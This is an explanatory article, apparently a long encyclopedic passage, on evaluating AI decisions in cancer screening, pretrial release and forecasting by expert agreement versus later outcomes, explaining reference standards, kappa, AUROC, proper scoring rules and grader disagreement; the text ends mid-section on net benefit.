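# Expert agreement and delayed outcomes as measures of AI decisions

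## Two ways to score a decision

Evaluators use both expert agreement and outcomes to score AI decisions such as diagnoses, ratings of a defendant's risk and forecasts. *Expert agreement* is how closely a system's decisions match those of qualified people judging the same cases, or how highly such people rate them. An *outcome score* compares the system's decisions with events observed afterward. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other, and the two can rank the same systems differently.

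Suppose three radiologists read a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) from a routine screening, and all three call it clear. An AI system reads the same images and calls them suspicious. The radiologists' reading takes precedence, so the woman goes home, and 18 months later her doctor diagnoses breast cancer. The AI's reading was a mistake if scored by expert agreement, but correct if scored by outcome.

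Researchers have found many real cases like this fictional example. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second of two human readers with Google's mammography AI for 45,602 past screening examinations in London. When a case needed settling, a pair of human readers made the final decision. These pairs overruled the AI on 93 women who were diagnosed with cancer, then or later. Of these cancers, 28 were *interval cancers*, meaning cancers missed at screening and diagnosed before the next screening or within a set period after it. Another 52 were found only at the next screening round, three years later.

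One flag that turns out to be right proves little, though. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, gave three radiologists the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers, mixed in with 90 normal ones. For 82 of the 119, the radiologists ultimately saw no reason for further examination. A commercial AI system gave 11 of those 82 women, or 13.4 percent, a suspicion score of 50 or more out of 100. These 11 cases resemble the fictional one. But the share scoring 50 or more was also 13.4 percent in the study's cancer-free comparison population, so the 11 successes look a lot like luck.

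The radiologists may also read a scan correctly and still be wrong about whether the woman has cancer. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the scans for 46 interval cancers. They knew that each woman had developed the disease, but still classed 19 of the scans as truly negative.

### From prediction to action

A *case* is one thing to judge, such as a woman's screening examination or a defendant's first appearance in court. A *prediction* is an estimate of something unknown about the case, usually a number. A *decision* is the choice that a person or system makes using the prediction, such as whether to call the woman back for tests. An *action* is what people then do, which may not match the decision. In the London study, the AI decided to recall those 93 women, but the human pairs stopped the recalls.

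A threshold turns the AI's prediction into a decision. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the same Google system silently alongside the human readers at two London screening services. At one service, the AI initially flagged 11.3 percent of women for recall, compared with 3.8 percent for the first human reader. The researchers then changed the threshold but not the model, and the AI's recall rate in the following weeks was 6.7 percent.

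To score a decision, an evaluator needs a *reference standard*, which is the answer they treat as correct. AI developers tend to call it "ground truth", though it is sometimes one doctor's opinion. For expert agreement, the reference standard is the experts' answer, and the score may be a plain percentage or Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. For an outcome score, the reference standard is what later happened. A common choice for forecasts stated as probabilities is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes.

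A single outcome is a noisy measure of how good a decision was. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how to assess decision-making without an answer key, distinguishes good decisions from good outcomes because outcomes also depend on how uncertain events turn out. In Washington, D.C., police rearrested 12 percent of the 19,007 defendants awaiting trial in the community in fiscal year 2025, according to *Key Data and Operational Information* (2026), from the city's pretrial services agency. A judge who releases a defendant with that ordinary level of risk has not necessarily judged badly if police rearrest the defendant a month later.

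### Umbrellas and rain dances

Choosing an action differs from predicting an event because the action may change the event. *Prediction Policy Problems*, by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, illustrates the difference with two toy examples. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know only how likely rain is. Someone who faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

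In symbols, let $Y$ be the outcome (rain), $X_0$ the action, and $\pi(X_0, Y)$ the payoff. The gain from a little more of the action is

$$\frac{d\pi}{dX_0} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y) + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}$$

The first term is the direct value of the action at a given level of rain, and calculating it requires a prediction of $Y$. The second is the value of the action's effect on the rain, and calculating it requires knowledge of cause and effect. The second term is zero for an umbrella, which doesn't affect the weather, and the first is zero for a rain dance, which has no direct value.

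"Prediction Policy Problems" uses the real example of hip and knee replacement, which makes sense only for patients who will live long enough to benefit from the new joint. The researchers predicted deaths between one and twelve months after surgery. They left out the first month because the operation itself can kill, and including those deaths would have mixed the effect of surgery into a prediction problem.

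Mammography is an intermediate case. The reading of a scan doesn't affect whether a woman has cancer, but recalling her leads to an earlier diagnosis, which changes what the records show and when. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that routine screening of 10,889 Scottish women found 106 cancers, and that doctors diagnosed 11 more with the AI's support. Without the AI, most of those 11 would presumably have been diagnosed later, as interval cancers or at the next screening round.

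In pretrial release, detention removes the event that the prediction was about, because a defendant in jail cannot skip court. New York's risk tool therefore predicts what happens under one action, release. The bench card from the city's Criminal Justice Agency (CJA, 2026) defines the predicted reappearance rate as the likelihood that a person attends every required court date *if* the judge releases that person on recognizance, meaning without bail or supervision. When the judge orders detention instead, nobody observes whether the person would have reappeared. That is a *counterfactual outcome*, meaning one that would have happened under a different decision.

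### Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC

Kelly and colleagues also ran the Google system on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five English screening services, with up to 39 months of follow-up. The counts below are calculated from their published totals and rates. In the last row, all figures except the total are approximate.

| | AI flagged | AI did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at this screening | 800 | 76 | 876 |
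| Interval cancer | 84 | 252 | 336 |
| Cancer found at the next screening | 198 | 591 | 789 |
| No cancer found | 6,500 | 107,500 | 113,972 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of positive cases that the system flags. It flagged 1,082 (800 + 84 + 198) of all 2,001 cancers in the table, or 54.1 percent. *Specificity* is the share of negative cases that the system leaves unflagged. It left about 107,500 of 113,972 unflagged, or 94.3 percent. The first human readers had a sensitivity of 43.7 percent and a specificity of 95.2 percent on the same women.

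If the evaluator counts only the cancers found at the screening itself, sensitivity rises to 800 / 876, or 91.3 percent, even though the AI's answers are the same. Specificity falls slightly to 94.1 percent, because 282 women (the 84 and the 198) move from the hits to the false alarms. In each of those 282 cases, as in the fictional case at the start, the screening service found no cancer at the time, the AI flagged the scan, and a cancer turned up later. The reference standard determines whether these cases count for or against the AI.

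The narrower count consists of confirmed cancers, so it measures more than expert agreement. It still depends heavily on the experts, because a cancer could be counted only if the readers had picked it up for further tests. Warren and colleagues report that, before arbitration, at least one of their two human readers had flagged every cancer found at screening. That result reflects how such cancers enter the records more than it reflects the readers' skill. Partly for this reason, *STARD 2015*, a guideline for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, warns that sensitivity and specificity are not fixed properties of a test.

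Both numbers also change with the threshold. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this because it depends only on how the model ranks cases. It is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three women with cancer get scores of 90, 60 and 20, and two women without cancer get 50 and 10. Of the six possible pairs of one woman with cancer and one without, the model puts five in the right order (it fails on 20 against 50), so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

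A system can have a high AUROC and still make poor decisions. In the London trial run, the system's AUROC, calculated per breast, was 0.98, as good as on the older scans, yet at one service the AI initially recommended recalling about three times as many women as the human reader did. AUROC, like sensitivity, also depends on the reference standard. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, a Norwegian study, reported an AUROC of 0.98 when it counted only cancers found at screening and 0.93 when it also counted interval cancers.

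The reference standard can be expert opinion instead of an outcome. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) follows the managers of a US hospital's radiology department as they assessed five AI tools. The developers of a tool that estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray reported a score of 0.989, which measured how well it matched radiologists' opinions. The developers of a mammography tool reported 0.93, which measured how well it matched biopsy results. Comparing the two scores would be a mistake, but a reader couldn't tell that from the numbers alone.

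### Cancer, courts and forecasts

Most of the evidence on the two scores comes from three settings. One is cancer diagnosis, where the experts are radiologists and other trained readers, and the outcome is a confirmed cancer. When the readers miss a cancer, it takes months or years to be confirmed. Of the 119 interval cancers in the Swiss study, doctors diagnosed 14 within six months of the scan and 39 in the last six months of the two-year window. An evaluator who ends follow-up early will therefore count some people who are later diagnosed with cancer as healthy, a problem statisticians call right censoring.

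In pretrial release, the experts are judges, and the outcome is whether the defendant returns to court or is arrested again before the case ends. Studies of recidivism, or reoffending, often follow people for around two years. Rearrest is a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for the offending that people care about. Pretrial data also have a problem called selective labels. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) points out that researchers see what released defendants did but never what detained ones would have done.

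Courts also show that an agreement rate alone does not establish whether the tool or the human is at fault. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment* compares the city's tool with judges' decisions in 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release on recognizance in 88 percent of them. In felony cases, judges followed such recommendations about half the time for nonviolent charges and less than a third of the time for violent ones, according to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025). The researchers held this disagreement against the judges, although in a hospital similar figures would count against the machine.

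In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) compared algorithms with laypeople, rather than judges, at predicting who would reoffend. The algorithms and the laypeople did about equally well in one dataset, and the algorithms did better in three others.

In forecasting, the experts are people with a record of good predictions, and the outcome is how the question resolves, which can take from days to years. The experts usually compete against the AI and are scored on the same events. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. De Neufville (2026) describes a similar result on another benchmark in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, with AI agents statistically indistinguishable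 from skilled humans by July 2026. An evaluator who cannot wait for the events can instead score an AI by how close its forecasts are to the experts'. Past events provide answers immediately, but an evaluator who uses them must watch for label leakage, in which information about the answer reaches the system's inputs when it would not be available in real use.

### Why evaluators use each score

The most obvious reason to use experts is speed. In the London trial run, the median time from scan to finished AI reading was under 18 minutes, and the first human reading followed about two days after the scan. The full outcome takes 39 months. Experts can also give an answer for every case, including patients who never come back and defendants who stay in jail. Sometimes expert judgment is the only measure available. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*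 (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) notes that there is often no single error-free test, so researchers ask a panel. Bone age is an example, since no later event reveals what a child's bone age "really" was.

Experts can judge reasons as well as answers. Warren and colleagues had records in which specialists outside the study had marked the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 cancers on which the human pairs had overruled the AI. The AI had failed to mark the right place in 36 of the 84. An outcome score based only on whether the woman had cancer counts the AI as correct in all 36.

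Expert answers can still be difficult to obtain. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* reports that the researchers wanted an answer key for a set of insurance-claims decisions but concluded that they could not produce a credible one, because it would be expensive and would depend on which experts they asked.

The main argument for using outcomes is that they do not depend on the experts being right. An AUROC of 1 against expert labels means that the system has reproduced the experts' answers, including their errors, so a system that correctly detects something they missed is marked wrong. The hospital managers in Lebovitz and colleagues' study began to worry about this after all five tools gave disappointing results in local trials. "Is the radiologist right? We don't know!" said one. For breast cancer, they wanted biopsies or long-term patient records, and one manager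 pointed out that it takes at least a year to find out whether a negative result was wrong. Such evidence is expensive and often unavailable, so when the hospital tested the two breast tools, it used one radiologist's judgment as the correct answer for most of the scans.

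## How an expert-agreement score is made

One radiologist's judgment, which the hospital used for most of its breast scans, is among the easiest reference standards to obtain. A more careful evaluator chooses several experts, decides what they will see, has them judge each case independently, settles their disagreements, and then compares the AI's answers with theirs. Each of these choices can change the score even if the AI stays the same.

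In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) took all of these steps with an AI system that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. The grades are none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative, the most advanced.

### Choosing the experts and what they see

Three retina specialists set the reference standard for the study, and three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs. The ophthalmologists' majority vote missed 16 percent of the cases that the specialists finally graded as moderate or worse. An AI would gain points for flagging those cases under the specialists' standard but lose points if the ophthalmologists' majority vote were the standard.

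Well-qualified people may also follow different rules. Some of the specialists treated fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the center of the retina (the disc is the head of the optic nerve) as a reason for referral, but the study's protocol set the limit at one diameter. Evaluators sometimes change the rule on purpose. At the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues studied, managers testing a tool that sorts chest X-rays by urgency decided to relabel enlarged hearts from "abnormal" to "normal".

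Experts' answers also depend on the information they are given. The managers found that radiologists reading scans for the developers of the mammography tool had not looked at the patients' earlier images, because the developers wanted the radiologists and the AI to work from the same information. That makes the comparison fair but unlike radiology in practice, where reading a scan without the earlier ones counts as malpractice.

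### Majority vote or discussion

The three retina specialists first graded the 1,813 photographs independently. They then discussed every photograph on which they had disagreed, until they reached a consensus. This produced two reference standards, one based on the majority vote before discussion and one based on the consensus after it.

After discussion, the specialists graded 210 photographs as moderate or worse. Their majority vote had put 25 of those, or 11.9 percent, in a lower category. A common problem was telling tiny bulges in the blood vessels from specks of dust on the lens. The AUROC of three versions of the AI, for detecting moderate or worse disease, depended on which standard the researchers used:

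| | Majority vote | Consensus after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original model with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The three versions rank the same way in both columns, but sharper images account for about three-quarters of the improvement from the first model to the last when measured by the majority vote, and about two-fifths when measured by the consensus. The differences are small, so these fractions are not very reliable.

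Discussion is slow and expensive, and it may produce a standard that ordinary doctors don't meet. All three specialists said they had been more precise in these sessions than doctors usually are in everyday practice.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest way to compare the AI with the experts is to count how often they give the same answer. This can be badly misleading when a condition is rare, because two readers who almost always say "no" will agree most of the time whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

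$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement, and $p_e$ is the rate expected if each reader had kept the same totals of positive and negative answers but assigned them to cases at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose an expert and an AI each read 100 scans and each find the condition in six:

| | AI: present | AI: absent | Total |
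|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: present | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Expert: absent | 5 | 89 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The AI and the expert agree on 90 of the 100 scans, so $p_o$ is 0.90. By chance they would both say "present" on 0.06 × 0.06 of the scans and both say "absent" on 0.94 × 0.94, so $p_e$ is 0.8872. Kappa is therefore 0.0128 / 0.1128, or about 0.11. The low figure is fair, since the AI found only one of the expert's six cases. An AI that never flagged anyone would agree with the expert on 94 scans and have a kappa of 0.

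If the condition were common, with 45 scans that both call positive, 45 that both call negative and 10 disagreements split evenly, the same 90 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether answers from five language models were correct. They agreed with one another 80 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model, but kappa was only 0.56 to 0.66. Percent agreement and kappa differed most for the two models that were seldom right.

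Kappa can also understate agreement. For *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared the realism of simulated patients in 41 scenarios. Most of the preferences they expressed were for the same simulator, so the agreement expected by chance was very high, and a version of kappa for several raters was −0.06 despite substantial raw agreement. An evaluator can avoid both problems by reporting raw agreement, kappa and the share of positive cases together.

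For ordered grades such as those for retinopathy, evaluators often use a weighted kappa, which counts a large disagreement more heavily than a small one. Krause and colleagues' final model had a weighted kappa of 0.84 with the consensus, and the six individual doctors' scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

If experts disagree with one another, an AI cannot agree with all of them. In *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) measured disagreement among pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue. A panel of three pathologists settled on a reference diagnosis for each biopsy. Another 115 practicing pathologists from eight US states each read a set of 60 biopsies without knowing what the panel or the other participants had decided. Their diagnoses matched the panel's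 in 5,194 of 6,900 readings (75.3 percent).

The average combines diagnoses with very different agreement rates. *Progress in Medicine* (2015), a year-end editorial in *PLOS Medicine*, gives the highest and lowest rates, 96 percent for invasive cancer and 48 percent for atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer). Jensen (2015), in a summary for clinicians, adds that the pathologists gave a milder diagnosis than the panel in 35 percent of atypia cases. The same pathologists would have had a lower overall agreement rate on a test set with more atypia.

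Readers drew opposite conclusions from the study. HealthDay (2015) reported that individual pathologists generally agree with the experts, while CLP's *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration* described pathologists' dismay at the suggestion that nearly a quarter of their diagnoses might be wrong. A diagnosis that differs from the panel's is not necessarily wrong, since the panel's three members were unanimous only 75 percent of the time before they conferred.

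Pathologists also sometimes disagree with their own earlier diagnoses. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists reread biopsies they had diagnosed months earlier. They repeated their own diagnosis 92 percent of the time for invasive cancer and 53 percent for atypia.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, work out what score an expert can expect under such conditions. Let $p$ be the probability that an expert gives the answer that most experts would give. If the experts judge independently and the evaluator treats the majority answer as correct, another expert's expected score is simply $p$. The probability of getting at least $r$ of $N$ cases right is

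$$P(\text{score} \ge r) = \sum_{k=r}^{N} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

When $p$ is 0.9, an expert has a 99 percent chance of getting at least 80 out of 100. When $p$ is 0.6, the chance is about 1 in 60,000. The expert's expected score is then 60, compared with 50 for someone flipping a coin, so a test of such cases barely separates the two.

This limit applies to experts, but a system can exceed it. Suppose 60 percent of radiologists favor the same answer on each scan. A system that always gave the favored answer would match a single radiologist 60 percent of the time, whereas a second radiologist would match the first only 52 percent of the time. The system would match the majority of a five-person panel 68 percent of the time, and the majority of a larger panel more often. An AI that outscores individual experts on contested cases may therefore only be good at guessing the popular answer.

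Elangovan and colleagues tested their argument on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had labeled each one, and three others served as the human competition. The table shows how often the three radiologists and Google's Gemini 3 matched the majority on whether an X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker:

| How the five radiologists split | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 |
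|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| 5 to 0 | 345 | 98% | 72% |
| All | 500 | 93% | 72% |

The AI looked nearly as good as a radiologist on X-rays that divided the panel, but it was 26 points behind on those where the panel was unanimous.

The researchers therefore advise evaluators to report results separately by level of expert agreement, especially when the overall score is below 80 percent. They also ask for the number of experts per case, and for the number of cases and the share of positives at each level. One of the study's most striking results, on enlarged hearts, shows why those last two figures matter. On F1, a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right, Gemini 3 was only 0.02 behind the radiologists overall but 0.35 behind on the unanimous cases. Only about six of those 162 unanimous X-rays showed an enlarged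 heart, so the larger gap is based on very few positive cases.

Another part of the study shows why the doctors compared with the AI should not also be on the panel. The researchers had no spare readers for about 200,000 German screening mammograms, so they drew the "human" answer at random from the labels that had set the reference standard. Wherever the two original doctors had agreed, the human score was automatically 100 percent. Krause and colleagues' figures for the retina specialists have a milder form of the same flaw, since those specialists helped set the reference standard.

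### Errors that a whole panel shares

In a big enough panel, the experts' mistakes cancel out if the mistakes are independent, meaning that one expert's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. If three such experts are each wrong on 20 percent of cases, their majority vote is wrong on 10.4 percent. With five experts, it is wrong on 5.8 percent.

Experts on a panel have had similar training and are looking at the same image, so they tend to go wrong on the same cases. If one scan in ten fools every expert in the same way, a panel of any size will be wrong on at least 10 percent of scans. The panel will also be unanimous on those scans, so sorting the results by agreement puts them among the cases that seem most certain.

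Discussion can fix some of these errors. When only one of three retina specialists had seen a tiny bulge, that specialist could point it out to the others, which a vote doesn't allow. But discussion may also spread a mistake if the person making it is senior or persuasive, and it can't help when the evidence is missing from the image. The specialists were also looking for swelling at the center of the retina, which generally requires a three-dimensional view, and they had only flat photographs. They used the fatty deposits as a stand-in, so all three could agree that an eye with swelling and no deposits was fine. For the 19 interval cancers whose scans radiologists classed as truly negative, the evidence was probably missing from the image too.

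### Know-what and know-how

The hospital managers encountered a different limit of expert labels when their five tools did poorly in local trials despite high reported scores. One manager called the brain tumor tool's outlines "atrocious" because they included part of the scalp and missed important parts of the tumor.

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing *know-what* from *know-how*. Know-what is knowledge that can be written down as an answer, such as "malignant" or a bone age of seven years and two months. Know-how is the practiced skill of reaching an answer certain enough to act on. A radiologist who is unsure about a shadow can look at last year's scan, check the patient's history or ask for an ultrasound. A label records the answer but not these steps, so an AI trained and scored on labels is trained and scored only on know-what. The breast ultrasound tool, for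 instance, worked from two cropped images, and a manager objected that it ignored important clinical information.

The distinction is useful, but the study is weaker evidence against expert labels than it first appears. The mammography tool had been scored against biopsies, and the ultrasound tool against biopsies or a doctor's diagnosis a year later, but both also disappointed the managers. The hospital also judged all five tools largely against its own experts, so some of the disappointing results may reflect disagreement between two groups of experts. The managers suspected this of the bone age tool and wondered whether its developers had followed different standards.

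Three of the five tools moved forward anyway, while the two breast tools remained in doubt. For brain tumors, the managers considered their existing measurement method so poor that a flawed tool seemed an improvement. For chest X-rays, they could tolerate false alarms because the tool only changed the order in which radiologists read the images.

### Grading the AI's answer

In all of these studies, the expert gives an answer and the AI has to match it. The alternative is to show experts the AI's answer and ask them to grade it. Matching works well for questions with one short answer, such as a retinopathy grade, but poorly for a page of medical advice, because two good doctors would write different pages.

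Grading also lets experts apply some of their know-how to the AI's reasoning, which is the best argument for the method. They can mark down a correct diagnosis that rests on a bad reason. They can also judge whether advice is proportionate. A chatbot that sent everyone with a headache to the emergency room would get a perfect score if only missed strokes counted, but any doctor would object. And experts can notice that an answer left out a warning about a dangerous drug combination, even if the patient wasn't taking the second drug and no later event would reveal the omission. A trial of an AI assistant in Kenya used expert ratings of care for this kind of judgment.

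Experts often agree least on these questions. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared answers to real questions from doctors without knowing which system had written each answer. The systems were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialized tool for clinicians. When two physicians compared the same pair of answers, their ratings were within one point of each other on a five-point scale about 75 percent of the time. Random choices would have been that close 52 percent of the time. Weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 for accuracy, clinical utility, source quality and completeness, and 0.09 for how easy an answer was to verify.

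The paper calls the higher range moderate to high, which is generous. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) notes that a kappa of 0.28 counted as "questionable" in field trials of psychiatry's diagnostic manual.

Other recent studies found a similar pattern. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians used a six-point scale to rate AI tools that advise patients on how urgently they need care. They gave exactly the same rating 90 percent of the time for use of medical jargon, 37.5 percent for the safety of the advice and 25 percent for the accuracy of the diagnosis. Overall, they matched exactly 48.7 percent of the time and came within one point 88.8 percent of the time, so counting near matches as agreement nearly doubles the figure. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), four physicians rated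 AI-written health summaries. Their intraclass correlation, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.65 for relevance, 0.42 for harm and −0.09 for whether the reasoning was justifiable. The paper attributes the last figure to each physician's own strict threshold. Even if so, such ratings are weak evidence about the summaries.

Better test questions would slightly reduce disagreement among graders. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, in which physicians decided whether a response met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. The rate was 28 percent when the question was ambiguous or lacked context, 13.4 percent when medicine has no clear answer, and 13.2 percent when nothing was uncertain. But these categories explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. Nearly all the cases had just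 two graders, so most disagreements were ties.

Averaging ratings from more graders makes the score more reliable. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), the averaged ratings of five experts had reliabilities of 0.75 to 0.94. By the standard conversion formula, a single expert's ratings would have had reliabilities of about 0.37 to 0.76. Because of averaging, Feng and colleagues' main result can also be sound even though individual physicians often disagreed. Across 1,156 comparisons, OpenEvidence came out ahead on all five criteria, and its win rate on accuracy exceeded its loss rate by about 25 percentage points.

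But averaging doesn't remove a preference that the graders share. Every system did better on accuracy and completeness when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5, which finished last, had the shorter answer in 83 percent of its comparisons. OpenEvidence ran the survey itself, emailing 12,000 physicians. About half of the 149 who completed it had OpenEvidence accounts, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among those who didn't.

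Using language models instead of physicians was much cheaper but gave worse results. The AI judges generally agreed with the physicians on the best system but ordered the others differently, and GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers. Even with the three AI judges pooled, the correlation between their rankings and the physicians' was about zero.

Feng and colleagues also discuss an earlier study that found the opposite: general-purpose models beat specialized tools, including OpenEvidence. Its 12 graders came from one institution and scored each answer separately, using a fixed rubric. The earlier study took its questions from an organization's ChatGPT account, while Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence. In both studies, the questions came from users of the kind of tool that did better.

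## How an outcome score is made

An evaluator can produce an outcome score without a panel of experts, but must still make several choices. The evaluator names the decision's goal, chooses a recorded event to represent it, decides how long to watch for that event, links each decision to the right person's records, and applies a formula that turns the results into a number.

In 2021, the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), a research agency in the US Justice Department, ran a contest to forecast which people on parole in Georgia would reoffend. According to White, Applegarth and colleagues (2022), in *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, the goal was to improve public safety and make justice fairer. NIJ counted a person as reoffending if they were arrested for a new felony or misdemeanor after parole began. Teams built their models on the records of about 18,000 parolees, then gave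 a probability of arrest for each of 7,807 others.

The arrest rate depended heavily on the length of follow-up. Police arrested 31 percent of the men in the second group within a year and about 59 percent within three years (calculated from the published counts). If police first arrested a man in his eighteenth month on parole, a model's low-risk rating for him would count as correct after one year of follow-up but wrong after three.

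Linking records also affects who counts as a success. The criminal histories the teams received covered only Georgia. If the outcome records had the same limit, a parolee arrested in Alabama would have counted as a success.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Let $p$ be the forecast probability of an event, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a single forecast, the two most common scoring rules are

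$$\text{Brier} = (p - y)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Logarithmic} = \begin{cases} -\ln p & \text{if } y = 1 \\ -\ln (1-p) & \text{if } y = 0 \end{cases}$$

The evaluator averages the score over all cases, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 has a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Its logarithmic scores are 0.36 and 1.20. NIJ used the Brier score. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open also uses it, while Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

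Glenn Brier proposed the first of these rules in 1950 because he wanted one that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). A rule is *proper* if forecasters can never expect a better score by reporting something other than what they believe, and *strictly proper* if doing so always worsens their expected score. Both rules are strictly proper.

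For the Brier score, a few lines of algebra are enough to show this. If the event's true probability is $q$, the expected score of a forecast $p$ is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on the forecast, because it comes from the uncertainty of the event. The term $(p-q)^2$ is zero when the forecast equals the true probability and positive otherwise.

Suppose a parolee's true chance of rearrest is 30 percent. The table shows what a forecaster can expect from five different forecasts. The last column is the chance of being right if the evaluator treats forecasts of 0.5 or more as "yes" and lower ones as "no".

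| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Chance of being "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | infinite | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 70% |
| **0.3** | **0.21** | **0.61** | 70% |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 30% |

The Brier and logarithmic scores can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that no amount of data will resolve the disagreement. For example, suppose a surgical complication has a true probability of 2 percent, and one model forecasts 0.1 percent while another forecasts 8 percent. The low forecast has the better expected Brier score (0.020 against 0.023), but the high one has the better expected logarithmic score (0.132 against 0.139). The logarithmic score penalizes near-certain forecasts much more heavily when they are wrong, so it suits decisions in which the main danger is overlooking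 a small risk.

A Brier score also means little without a baseline, because rare events are easier to score well on. The NIJ results include two simple baselines:

| Brier score | Men, first year | Women, third year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent for everyone | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| The average arrest rate for everyone | 0.215 | 0.130 |
| Best winning entry | 0.190 | 0.114 |

The winning forecasts reduced the error by about 12 percent for both men and women, compared with giving everyone the average rate. The forecasts for women look far better than those for men because police arrested only 15 percent of the remaining women in the third year, so even giving everyone the average rate produced a low score.

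### Accuracy at a threshold

Many studies instead report accuracy, the share of yes-or-no predictions that are right. As the last column of the first table shows, a forecaster gets the same accuracy for claiming that rearrest is impossible as for giving the true chance of 30 percent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to building models for fast decisions, adds that accuracy depends on the chosen threshold, which can hide how good the probabilities are.

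NIJ's fairness prizes had a version of this problem. NIJ reduced a team's accuracy score if its false positive rate differed between Black and white parolees, which made the combined score improper even though the Brier score is proper. A false positive was a forecast of 0.5 or more for someone whom police did not arrest. NIJ's baselines that used average arrest rates never forecast a probability that high, so they had no false positives and no penalty. *Prelim results for NIJ Recidivism Challenge* (Wheeler, 2021) reports that one prize-winning team deliberately biased its predictions to meet the fairness constraint.

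A threshold of 0.5 is also wrong for most medical decisions. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) used data from 894 women who had surgery to examine a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Doctors often recommend more extensive surgery when the chance is at least 10 percent, which implies that they would accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a woman with cancer.

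The model's probabilities were too low, since there were 23 percent more cancers than it predicted. When the researchers corrected them, every strictly proper measure improved, but accuracy at the 10 percent threshold got worse. The higher probabilities put more women over the threshold, which caught more cancers but also flagged more benign tumors. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and a flagged benign tumor equally, although the doctors' threshold implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad.

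*Net benefit* is a score that includes this trade-off. With a threshold $t$, it is

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

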